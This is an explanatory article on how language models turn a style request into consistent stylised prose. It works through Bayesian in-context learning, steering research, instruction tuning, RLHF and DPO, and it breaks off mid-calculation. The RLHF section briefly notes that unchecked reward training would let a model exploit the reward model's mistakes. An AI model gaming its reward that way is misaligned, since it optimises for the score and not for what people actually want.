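# How instruction-tuned language models turn a style description into coherent stylised text

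## What the model is asked to do, and the parts it has to do it with

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time by calculating which piece is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models that also follow instructions, which can specify the style of an answer as well as its subject. A user may type "Tell how a man missed his train, in the manner of the King James Bible" and get back a page or more of fluent prose that resembles that 1611 translation. People have made such requests since ChatGPT's first days. Gizmodo's *The world learns robots can write poems* describes a viral one from December 2022, which asked for a King James verse on how to get a peanut butter sandwich out of a VCR.

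A response to the request about the train might begin like this:

> 1 And it came to pass on the second day of the week, that a certain man rose up late, and his bread was yet in his hand.
> 2 And he went forth unto the station, and he ran; for the hour was come.
> 3 And when he was come unto the platform, behold, the train was gone, and the lights thereof were afar off.
> 4 And he cried unto the porter, saying, When cometh another?
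> 5 And the porter answered and said, Thou art late: there goeth none until the evening.

In plain modern English, a man overslept on Monday, ran to the station with his breakfast in his hand, found that his train had just left, and learned from a porter that there was no other until the evening. These events are content, and most of what the verses add to them is style.

| In the verses | Plain equivalent | What makes it biblical |
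| --- | --- | --- |
| "cometh", "goeth" | comes, goes | archaic verb ending |
| "Thou art" | you are | archaic pronoun for one person |
| "unto" | to | archaic preposition |
| "the lights thereof" | its lights | no use of "its" |
| "And he went forth … and he ran" | running to the station, he … | clauses joined by "and" |
| numbered units of a clause or two | a paragraph | verse layout and rhythm |

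Some of these habits are easier to caricature than to imitate correctly. The translators used "thou" for one person and "ye" for several, and they never used "its", so an imitation can go wrong by addressing a crowd as "thou" or by using "its". The long strings of "and" come from the Hebrew. In Columbia Magazine's *A Feat of Biblical Proportions*, the translator Robert Alter praises the King James Version for following the parallel clauses of Hebrew syntax and for keeping the Hebrew's plain verbs, such as "was" and "went", where modern versions use livelier ones.

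### Style and content

A text's style is its word choice, syntax, rhythm and tone, and its content is the events, facts and subject it presents. Bible translations are convenient for studying style separately from content, because so many people have translated the same verses. Carlson, Riddell and Rockmore (2018), in *Evaluating prose style transfer with the Bible*, collected 34 English versions and matched their passages by verse number. They compared the wording of whole versions using BLEU, a score out of 100 for shared runs of words. The King James Version scored about 69 against the American Standard Version, a close relative, and about 18 against the Bible in Basic English, which uses a very small vocabulary.

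Style also involves more than individual sentences. The survey *Text Style Transfer* (2024) includes how paragraphs are organised and the devices that link the parts of a text. By contrast, *Low-Level Linguistic Controls for Style Transfer and Content Preservation* (2019) proposes counts of surface features, such as personal pronouns, prepositions and punctuation marks, as an excellent definition of literary style. Such counts would capture much of the King James style, but they would not detect when a story opens in the right voice and then develops like a newspaper report.

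No definition separates style from content completely. In *The Art of Bible Translation*, Alter argues that biblical style is "not some sort of aesthetic embellishment" of a message that exists apart from it. His example is Noah's ark. In the King James, "the ark went upon the face of the waters", but some modern translators find "went" too simple and have the ark drift. Drifting suggests that the ark had no rudder, which is not in the Hebrew, so the change in style also changed the content.

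A parable is an even harder case because short biblical tales about "a certain man" often end with a lesson. A model that follows the form may well end the story of the train with a warning to watch for the hour. The warning is part of the style, but it also adds a message the user didn't ask for. A request for Hemingway's style can change the subject matter too. In 2020 an experimenter asked GPT-3, a model from OpenAI, to rewrite in Hemingway's style a sentence about a man who gets up early to watch soccer on television and loses a bet on Messi. In the new version, the man had a hangover, watched the horse races and lost his money on Secretariat.

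*From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) holds that if a text cannot take on an attribute without changing its meaning, that attribute is not a proper target for a meaning-preserving rewrite. By that test, "in the style of Hemingway" is only partly a style request. *Contextualizing Variation in Text Style Transfer Datasets* (2021) treats the distinction as a matter of degree, since styles differ in how many of their words carry both manner and meaning. The second view fits the train story better, because replacing "to" with "unto" leaves the meaning unchanged, "a certain man" changes it very little, and the moral at the end changes it more.

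The overlap also makes style hard to measure, as Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, showed with Bible translations. They trained classifiers to tell which translation a passage came from, and varied how far the translations shared passages in the training data. Their measure of sharing is

α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S)

where C is the identity of the passage and S the translation. H(S) is the uncertainty about which translation a text belongs to, and I(C; S) is the part of that uncertainty that disappears once one knows which passage it is. At α = 0 each translation supplies different passages, so subject matter alone gives away the answer. At α = 1 all translations supply the same passages and only the wording can help. With two translations, a classifier that trained at α = 0 scored 94.9% on test data of the same kind, and 55.3% once the translations shared their passages,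 when guessing would score 50%. A classifier that trained at α = 1 stayed between 85.9% and 88.6% on every test.

The first classifier had learned mostly content, which could not be seen from its 94.9% score. An automatic judge with the same weakness might accept a response as biblical because it was full of shepherds and deserts. A missed train is a good test topic because the Bible has no railways, so the biblical style has to come from the language.

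### Three ways to ask

A user can name a style, describe it or supply a sample of it. A name, such as "in the manner of the King James Bible", leaves the model to supply the features from what it has learned about texts associated with that name. A description lists features, such as archaic verb endings, clauses joined by "and", and short numbered verses. It can specify a style that has no name, but it will always be incomplete. For example, few users would think to forbid "its", which the King James Bible almost never uses. A sample, such as the Genesis chapter in which the flood begins, pasted in with the instruction to write like this, includes features that users couldn't list. But it doesn't mark which parts are style and which are content, so the model may copy the flood as well as the clauses joined by "and".

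Earlier systems offered no such choice. Researchers treated changing style as translation within one language and trained each system on pairs of matching sentences. Carlson and colleagues cite one system, which turned modern English into Shakespeare's, as impressive for its time. It did best with a hand-made dictionary of about 1,500 Shakespearean words.

GPT-3 was already writing literary parodies in mid-2020, although it was a base model, trained only to predict the next piece of existing text and not to follow requests. Literary Hub's *From Hemingway-inspired fan fiction to pun-filled poems* reprinted several samples that the writer Gwern Branwen had posted, including a Harry Potter parody after Jane Austen in which "a broken Harry is in want of a book". It also presented a Hemingway version as GPT-3's own work, which overstated the model's contribution, because Branwen's method was to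 write the first two or three sentences of an example parody himself.

When Branwen asked for the plot of a famous novel in Hemingway's "terse, manly, hardboiled" style without including an example, GPT-3 tended to answer with a profane one-line review of the book. That reply is a plausible continuation of the text but a useless response to the request, even though the request both named the author and described his style. Once the text contained an example of a parody, GPT-3 produced more, for authors the list identified only by name. The results were uneven, and under Orwell's name it returned the opening sentence of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* word for word. Branwen also selected which samples to show, keeping perhaps one in every three to five.

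A base model could already write in many styles, but it did not reliably respond to a bare request. Chatbots now run on tuned models, which have been trained further on requests and responses, and a bare request is usually enough.

### From the request to the next word

A language model works on tokens, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes as units that can be whole words or smaller pieces of words. "Cometh" might be one token, or it might be "com" followed by "eth". Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, about 51,000 of them in GPT-3's case, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

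p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice less predictable as it rises. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities (sampling), adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. After "And he went forth", the likely candidates include "unto", "to" and "into". At T = 1, raising the score of "unto" by 2 multiplies its odds against "to" by e², or about 7.4. To affect the text, a style request must ultimately change scores like these.

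The model has to keep to the style at every token. Suppose each of 1,000 tokens carried an independent 1% risk of a jarring modernism. The passage would contain about ten on average, and about one passage in 23,000 would contain none. A model that regularly produces pages without modernisms must therefore have a much lower risk at each token.

The story also has to make sense, and its content often conflicts with its style. In the King James Bible, "train" means a retinue or the skirt of a robe, and "platform" hardly suits the period, but the story needs both words in their modern senses. The porter has said that nothing leaves before evening, so no train can come at noon in verse 12. The question is how eight words, "in the manner of the King James Bible", can shift thousands of later token choices in a consistent direction while the story still makes sense.

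The structure of the network limits the possible answers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token the network keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that list. *CircuitSteer* (2026) gives the update as

h₍ₗ₊₁₎ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

where hₗ is the list on arrival at layer l and Fₗ is the computation of that layer. The value of such a list at a given layer is an activation. Gaperon, the model under study in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. After the last layer, one further step converts the final token's list into the scores for the next token.

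Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens into the current one, and a small network called an MLP works only on the current token (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). Information flows only forwards through the text, so when the model chooses the 900th token of its response, the style request can affect that choice only through attention heads. They may copy from the words of the request, from later tokens whose activations already carry some of its information, or from the 899 tokens of biblical prose produced so far, which are themselves a sample of the style. These routes can operate together, and the finished text alone does not show which ones the model used. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller technical account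 of the components.

Researchers have to look inside the network or interfere with it to tell such routes apart. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a text is formal, from the activations. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another to test its effect. A steering vector is a direction in activation space that researchers add to the activations during generation to push the output towards some property. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that represents each activation using a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that single features will match recognisable concepts.

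Several of these tools assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, and that a longer step in that direction means more of the concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports good support for the claim that some concepts work this way, but also that the stronger claim, that all concepts do, is false for some models. The style of the King James Bible combines many features, including its verb endings, its pronouns, its frequent use of "and" and the absence of the word "its", so it may not correspond to any single direction.

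## Styles learned in pretraining, and writing in a style as inference

A base model learns styles as a by-product of learning to predict text. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability it assigns to each token that comes next in the training text. The text comes from novels, car manuals, forum arguments, Bible translations and many other sources, usually without a source label.

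The source of a text still affects which word is likely to come next. After "And he went", a modern thriller is likely to continue with "back" or "to", and the King James Bible with "forth", "up" or "out". A model that used the same probabilities for both would predict both badly. Training therefore favours any internal calculation that helps to distinguish them, even though nobody has programmed a concept of style into the network.

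### Working out what kind of text this is

The words "and he ran" could appear in more than one kind of book, so to predict what follows them, a model needs evidence from earlier sentences, perhaps a "thou" or a verse number. That evidence may be far back in the text. Documents tend to stay the same kind throughout, so a model that infers the kind early can predict the rest better. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) bases its theory on this long-range coherence.

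Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, makes a similar argument about authors. Training text doesn't directly record what its writers believed or wanted, but their beliefs and goals affected what they wrote. A model that infers properties of the likely author, including their writing style, from the words so far can use those properties to predict the next words, and later to generate text.

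*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tests how much a document's source matters by putting its web address in front of the text for the first 90% of training. The paper gives the example of texts about Tim Cook, the longtime head of Apple, which include a meme, a biography, an interview and a financial report. Adding the addresses sped up training. Tests with hashed addresses, which replace the readable words with a meaningless code, helped to show that the labels work mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

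Labels can also hurt performance. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on artificial text from random grammars whose hidden properties the researchers controlled. Training with labels improved performance when a later, unlabelled prompt was long enough to reveal those properties, and worsened it when the prompt was too short. A likely reason is that a model trained with labels gets less practice at inferring the source from little evidence. Ordinary pretraining gives a lot of this practice, because the model must infer what it can from the first few words of every document.

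### The formula

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task or a manner from its prompt, with no change to its weights. Xie and colleagues explain it as Bayesian inference, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. They suppose that each pretraining document arises in two steps: chance first selects a latent concept, an unobserved property of the whole document, and the concept then determines how likely each sequence of tokens is. If the latent concept is a style s, a model that has matched such data exactly will predict like this:

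p(next token | text) = Σₛ p(next token | s, text) × p(s | text)

The first factor is the probability of a token if the text is in style s. The second is the probability that the text is in style s, given everything so far. Researchers often call this second probability the model's belief in s, and the word need not mean anything more. The model can add up the predictions for all the styles, each weighted by its belief in that style, so it does not have to pick one.

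Xie and colleagues use "concept" to mean something broader than style. Their example is the Wikipedia biography, in which a name is usually followed by a nationality and then an occupation. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the likely next word after "Marie Curie was" is "Polish", because the earlier lines make a name followed by a nationality the most probable pattern. Literary style fits the same formula if we treat "in the manner of the King James Bible" as evidence about what kind of text comes next.

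This may also explain why GPT-3 gave odd replies when asked for a Hemingway plot summary without an example. Such a request could be followed by a parody, but equally by a joke or a dismissive comment, and the model assigned some probability to each. An example parody in the prompt would have ruled out most of the alternatives.

### A worked example

Suppose that there are only two styles, biblical and modern prose, and that biblical documents are outnumbered 1,000 to 1. Before any text appears, the odds of biblical to modern are 1 to 1,000. The prompt then asks for a story in the manner of the King James Bible. Those words can come before modern prose, for instance in an essay on translation, but let them be 5,000 times likelier before biblical prose. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio:

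1/1,000 × 5,000 = 5

The posterior odds are 5 to 1, which is a probability of 5/6, or 83%. (All these figures are invented to make the arithmetic easy.)

The story soon reaches a point where the two styles tend to use different words, such as "cometh" and "comes". Call the word at such a point a marked word, and suppose it is archaic 95% of the time in biblical prose and 5% of the time in modern prose. The formula then gives the probability of an archaic word as 0.95 × 5/6 + 0.05 × 1/6, or 80%. The program adds the word it draws to the text, where it becomes part of the evidence for the next prediction. An archaic word multiplies the odds of biblical prose by 95/5, or 19, and a modern one divides them by 19.

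| Marked word drawn | Probability | New odds, biblical to modern | New belief in biblical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| archaic | 80% | 95 to 1 | 99% |
| modern | 20% | 5 to 19 | 21% |

One word has moved the belief a long way, but the average has stayed where it was:

4/5 × 95/96 + 1/5 × 5/24 = 5/6

When the model generates the text itself, its belief about which style the request called for has to behave like a martingale, meaning that the belief's expected value after the next word equals its present value. If the expected value were higher, there would already be grounds for a higher belief now. The model's own output therefore can't, on average, add information about the requested style.

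The balance depends on sampling at a temperature of 1, which draws words with the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature favours whichever style is already more likely. For example, if the marked word is a choice between two tokens, a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of the archaic one from 80% to 94%. The average belief in the archaic style after one word then rises from 83% to 94%.

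### Why each passage settles

Within a single passage, each marked word makes the next one more likely to be of the same kind. After an archaic word, the probability that the next marked word is archaic rises from 80% to 94%, and after a modern word it falls to 24%. So although the belief's average stays constant at 83%, the belief does not hover there within a passage, and the prose does not come out mostly biblical with modern patches.

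Joseph Doob's 1949 theorem guarantees that a martingale with fixed upper and lower limits, such as a probability, eventually settles on a value. Here it can settle only at 0% or 100%, because another marked word would still move any value in between. Five in six passages end up biblical and the rest modern, so the average over many passages remains 83%. Once nine of ten marked words have been archaic, the odds are about 85 billion to 1 in favour of biblical, so a stray "comes" makes no practical difference, although one at the very beginning is much more likely to make the passage end up modern.

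A model that ignored its own output would draw an archaic word 80% of the time at every marked point, so a passage with 20 such points would contain about four modernisms on average. The inferring model produces about one in a passage that has settled into biblical prose. The account therefore explains how a request that leaves doubt about the style can still lead to a consistent page, because the first few sentences remove the doubt, partly by chance, and the rest of the text follows them.

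A request that fails one time in six is not much use. To reduce failures to one in 1,000 with the same prior, the request would have to be about a million times more likely to appear before biblical prose than before other text, instead of 5,000 times. Alternatively, further training could greatly raise the prior probability of whatever style a user names.

The example simplifies by treating each marked word as independent evidence. In real prose, "cometh" makes "goeth" more likely for reasons unrelated to which translation one is reading, so the real odds should grow by less than a factor of 19 with each marked word.

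### Small models that learn to infer

Xie and colleagues built an artificial language to test whether ordinary training produces this behaviour. Each of its five concepts was a hidden Markov model, a process that moves randomly between unobserved states and emits tokens. They trained small transformers on 1,000 documents, totalling about 10 million tokens, then prompted them with up to 64 short examples from one concept. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples.

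Their theorem explains both trends. After n examples, the weight on a wrong concept relative to the right one is roughly exp(n × r), where r is the wrong concept's average log-probability advantage over the right one per example. When r is negative, this weight shrinks exponentially as n grows. However, a prompt made of separate examples looks unlike any pretraining document, since a biography does not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof works if each example provides more information about the concept than these unnatural joins remove, and longer examples provide more.

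Extra examples in the prompt did not help when the training data contained only one concept, because there was nothing to infer. They also did not help when the model was trained on random sequences that included every possible pair of tokens. Learning from the prompt depended on training documents that differed from one another but were each internally consistent, as the texts in a library generally are.

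Prompts from concepts absent from training also failed. This matters for the missed train example because pretraining data contain the King James Bible and many stories about trains, but very few stories about trains in King James prose. Using the factor p(next token | s, text) means assuming that the model can continue such a story once the style is known. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might manage new combinations by splitting a concept into meaning and syntax and learning operations that apply to both old and new pairs, but they did not test this. Bayesian inference can explain how the model comes to favour biblical prose, but not how it writes about a missed train in that style.

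There is some evidence that trained networks store beliefs internally. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) trained a transformer on the output of a small random process with three hidden states. For each input, it calculated the ideal probabilities of the three states, which form a fractal when plotted. A simple linear map recovered a close copy of that fractal from the residual stream. Learning to predict tokens had been enough to make the network track the hidden states that produced them. The experiment covered only three hidden states, far fewer than the number of styles in a library.

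### Odds in a tuned model

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, applied the arithmetic of odds to a real tuned model. They worked with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log evidence

In the biblical example, the sum is −6.9 + 8.5 = 1.6. The researchers proposed that examples in a prompt add to the evidence, while a steering vector changes the prior, because it pushes the output in the same direction whatever the prompt contains.

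Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a tuned open model with about 8 billion parameters. They asked it whether it would say a given statement, and it answered yes or no. Before the question came up to 128 others, each with the answer that a certain persona would give. Three of the personas were psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic, and two held nihilistic views. The researchers also added a steering vector for the persona, which they had computed by comparing average activations, at many different strengths. They then fitted this formula to the probability of an answer in character:

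log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am

N is the number of examples, and m is the steering strength. The constant b stands for the prior odds, γ and α describe how evidence builds up, and a is the effect of one unit of steering.

In the formula, examples and steering both add to the log odds, so one can substitute for the other. With the illustrative values b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the model is equally likely to answer in and out of character after 16 examples, since √16 = 4. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds reduces the number of examples needed to 4. Near such a crossing point, a few more examples or a little more steering can change the behaviour abruptly.

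Predicted and actual probabilities correlated at r = 0.98, averaged over the five personas, on steering strengths that the researchers had left out of the fitting. The predicted crossing points correlated with the real ones at 0.97. Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B gave overall correlations of 0.97 or 0.98. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

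These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. The formula has four adjustable constants for each persona and model, and Bigelow and colleagues fitted it to averages over 100 random prompts, so it describes typical behaviour, not the response to any one prompt. Each test left out a few neighbouring steering strengths, so most predictions were interpolations between strengths included in the fit. The formula also needs the exponent α because the model gained evidence more slowly than an ideal reasoner with independent examples, which would gain it in proportion to N. The researchers took this correction from earlier measurements. The formula stopped working under strong steering, when answers drifted towards an even split between yes and no. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

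The larger problem for studying style is that the model gave only short answers. A yes or no can show that a persona has become more probable, but not how a style shapes a sentence or lasts for a page. If the result did carry over to style, several pasted verses of Genesis would count as evidence for biblical prose, and a steering vector for biblical prose would raise its prior, so the model would need fewer verses to adopt the style.

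### Beliefs while reading a story

A story is more complicated evidence than a run of examples that all point the same way, because it can begin cheerfully, turn grim and recover. In *Stories in Space* (May 2026), Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read short synthetic stories and, after each sentence, rate from 0 to 10 how well a concept applied to the story so far. The concepts came in three groups of six: emotions, genres and an arbitrary collection for comparison.

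In one story, a boy finds a lantern, falls into a hole and rescues some creatures from a cave. The happiness rating drops when he falls, the sadness rating rises when he meets the frightened creatures, and both reverse at the end.

To look for the same information inside the network, the researchers then ran the story through the model without any question, recorded the activations after each sentence, and trained linear probes to predict the ratings the model gave when asked. At layer 9, on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.09 for both emotions and genres and 0.11 for the arbitrary concepts. So the model was already computing something close to its eventual answer without being asked about concepts such as happiness or adventure.

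The researchers' best-known figures come from comparing two maps of the concepts, one made from the ratings and one from the activations. On the ratings map, concepts that apply at similar points in stories lie close together. The distances between concepts on the two maps correlated at 0.92 for emotions and 0.89 for genres. However, six concepts give only 15 pairwise distances, and the arbitrary group reached 0.71, so a good part of the agreement does not depend on the concepts forming a natural family.

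The researchers used steering to test whether these activations affect the ratings or merely accompany them. Adding a probe's direction at one layer had no lasting effect, because later layers cancelled the change. Adding it across seven layers did have an effect, as did adding a single-layer vector built from differences in average activations. Steering also changed the ratings for neighbouring concepts, so that steering towards sadness raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The distances on the map partly predicted these side effects, with correlations of 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for genres.

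The genre results come closest to literary style, but the model was asked about a story's "thematic content", so it could rate a story as an adventure because of the hole and the cave, regardless of how the sentences sounded. Liu and colleagues' Bible classifier confused style with subject in the same way. The experiments also mainly concern reading. The steering changed ratings of existing stories, and Bigelow and colleagues leave the writing of long texts to future work. They add to the persona results by showing that a model's beliefs can rise and fall over the course of an ordinary narrative, and that its activations carry those beliefs before it is asked about them.

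### Do real models obey the rule?

The martingale property gives critics of the Bayesian account something to test. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied it to predictions instead of beliefs:

p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

Z₁, Z₂ and so on are observations such as coin flips. Given the first n, a Bayesian model must assign the same probabilities to the next observation as to one k steps ahead, averaged over everything that might happen in between. The marked words follow this rule. At the start of the story, the first has an 80% chance of being archaic. The second has a 94% chance if the first is archaic and a 24% chance if it isn't, so its overall chance is also 80% (0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 24%).

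Falck and colleagues gave several models, including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a series of observations to continue. After 50 flips of a biased coin, most models stayed within the expected range over the next 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. More models strayed over 100 flips. All but GPT-3.5 clearly failed a test with random numbers drawn from a bell curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on short texts about patients with or without a symptom and a disease. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They call the fault "introspective hallucinations" because a model has made up information if its predictions change on average when its own output is added to its input.

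They also noticed that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coin flips than the largest GPT-3 model, and suggested instruction tuning as a possible reason. If they are right, the account may fit base models better than the tuned models that people actually ask to write in a style.

The test applies only to exchangeable data, such as coin flips, whose order carries no information. The order of verses matters, because the porter cannot answer before the man has asked. A biblical story may properly use "saith" more often in its dialogue than in its opening, so a changing rate of archaic words would not show that the model reasons badly. A fair test for style would have to separate changes that suit the story from a real loss of the style, and none of these experiments does this.

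Even for exchangeable data, these failures may not matter much. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) agree that no current transformer matches an exact Bayesian predictor, but they also measure how much worse its predictions are. They give the loss in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin flip. After 256 symbols, Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.020 bits per prediction on sequences built from two distinct symbols and 0.039 on sequences built from four. Its predictions were also closer to Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies of the symbols so far, especially when it had seen few symbols.

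Much of the remaining error came from the way a transformer encodes the position of each token. Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers without position information, and these gave the same prediction for every ordering of the same symbols. A model needs this information to write stories, so this source of error is hard to avoid.

Another reply is that the violations may be temporary. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly. Its probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then steadied. The researchers suspect that a model's past answers give it information about its own uncertainty, and that a few answers are enough. Pasting in five answers from earlier, separate runs removed most of the initial shift. *Position: The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025)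 describes similar early instability in networks trained specifically for Bayesian prediction. Steady probabilities are limited evidence of Bayesian inference, though. Kim and colleagues point out that the martingale property is necessary for such inference but not sufficient, and a model's predictions can be perfectly steady but badly wrong.

Some of the error may lie in the prior rather than the updating. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that models began with mistaken expectations about coins, then revised them in broadly the right way. Actual flips also outweighed an explicit statement of the coin's bias. If the same holds for prose, a pasted sample should outweigh a description that contradicts it. The more recent *BayesBench* (2026) found faults in the updating as well. Over 100 flips, the models' estimates usually moved in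 the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones frequently became far too confident. With styles, overconfidence would make a model commit to one style sooner than the evidence justified.

On balance, the Bayesian account is a good approximation for simple sequences and short answers, but it is untested for pages of styled prose. It describes the probabilities a model should assign, but not the circuit that computes them. Chlon and colleagues came closest to identifying such a circuit in the coin-flip task. They took the part of Qwen2.5-7B's activations that carried the running count of symbols in one prompt and copied it into the activations for another, which restored about 88% of the difference in the scores. Copying random parts of the same size had almost no effect.

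Nobody has done the equivalent for a model's belief that the text is biblical prose, and a simpler mechanism could produce much of the same behaviour. Attention heads that only copied recent word forms would make another "-eth" more likely after each "-eth". The passage would then settle into an archaic style even if the network had no representation of the style as a whole.

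## What instruction tuning and preference training add

A base model may be able to write in the King James style and still not do so when asked. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a tuned version of GPT-3, gives an example of this problem. Given the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences," GPT-3 produced a list of more prompts, beginning with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old."

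Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage." On a web page, a one-line task often belongs to a list of tasks. GPT-3 could therefore follow the request about the missed train with another writing exercise, such as "Tell how a woman lost her keys, in the manner of Charles Dickens". On a forum, the next line might be "Thanks in advance!" or a complaint about people posting their homework.

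### Learning from example responses

Instruction tuning trains the model on requests followed by good responses, which removes most of the doubt about what should follow a request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote responses to some 13,000 prompts. Some of the prompts came from the contractors, who were told to make the tasks diverse, and others came from customers using earlier versions of the model. In a sample of customers' prompts, 46% were requests for open-ended writing and 7% were requests for rewriting. One illustrative prompt is for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal.

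For training, a program joins each request x and its response y into one text, usually with special markers to show where each begins. The model predicts every token of the response from the request and the response tokens before it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, except that developers usually count only the response tokens. The request serves only as context, so the model is trained to answer requests rather than to produce more of them.

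The training signal is strongest where the model predicts worst. Training raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose a demonstration begins "And it came to pass", and the base model gives "And" a 2% chance of being the first word of the response. Then 1 − p is 0.98. Several verses later, the model may give the next archaic word a 95% chance because the earlier verses are in its context, so 1 − p is only 0.05. Much of what instruction tuning teaches should therefore concern the first few words of a response.

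When the tuning data contain thousands of different requests, a change that connects descriptions in general to matching text reduces the loss on many examples at once, although the model could in principle memorise a separate response to each request. For example, using the words of the request to decide what kind of text comes next helps the model predict a limerick about taxes, a stern letter to a landlord and a pirate's shopping list. The model can then write biblical prose on request even if the tuning data contain none, provided that it learned the style in pretraining.

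InstructGPT did generalise in this way, although Ouyang and colleagues did not test literary styles. More than 96% of its tuning data was in English, yet it sometimes followed instructions in other languages, and it could summarise and answer questions about computer code. The variety of its tuning data seems to have mattered. The researchers also tuned separate versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks with instructions. Raters preferred InstructGPT's responses to theirs 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. The researchers partly attributed this to the collections' emphasis on classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers wanted.

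Developers can also create training pairs by starting with an existing text and having a model write a request that the text would answer well. For example, the flood story in Genesis could become the response to "Tell how a great flood covered the earth, in the manner of the King James Bible." This provides long responses in a genuine style, which few contractors could write. But these texts use the style only for its usual subjects, so the pairs include no examples of, say, a railway platform described in biblical prose. Companies rarely publish their tuning data, so it is hard to know how much of a chatbot's skill at imitation comes from pairs like these.

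### Learning from comparisons

Judging a parody is easier than writing one, and preference training makes use of this. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and nine responses give 36 pairs to compare. The researchers then trained a reward model, a network that reads a request and a response and returns a single number r(x, y). For each pair, its loss is

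loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here y_w is the response the contractor preferred and y_l is the other one. The difference between two rewards is the log odds that a person will prefer the first response, so a difference of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance. These judgements are noisy. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the reward models predicted their choices with about 72% accuracy.

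Next, the tuned model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If this went on without limit, the model would learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the model as it stood after instruction tuning:

maximise E[ r(x, y) − β log( p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) ) ]

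E is the average over prompts and the model's own responses, and β sets the strength of the penalty. (OpenAI's final version also mixed in some ordinary pretraining text.) For a given prompt, this objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between p and the following distribution:

p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero only when they are identical, so p* is the best solution.

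Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, aims for the same solution without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for p* gives the reward in terms of probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log( p*(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

When one response's reward is subtracted from another's, the Z(x) terms cancel. DPO puts the difference into the reward model's loss, with the model in training in place of p*:

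loss = −log σ( β log[p(y_w | x) / p_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[p(y_l | x) / p_ref(y_l | x)] )

Training then raises the probability of the preferred response, relative to the reference model, and lowers that of the rejected one.

Suppose that after instruction tuning, 10% of the responses to the train request are in convincing biblical prose and 90% are not. Let every convincing response have a reward 2 higher than every other response, with β = 0.5. The formula multiplies the odds by exp(2 / 0.5), or about 55:

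1/9 × 54.6 = 6.07

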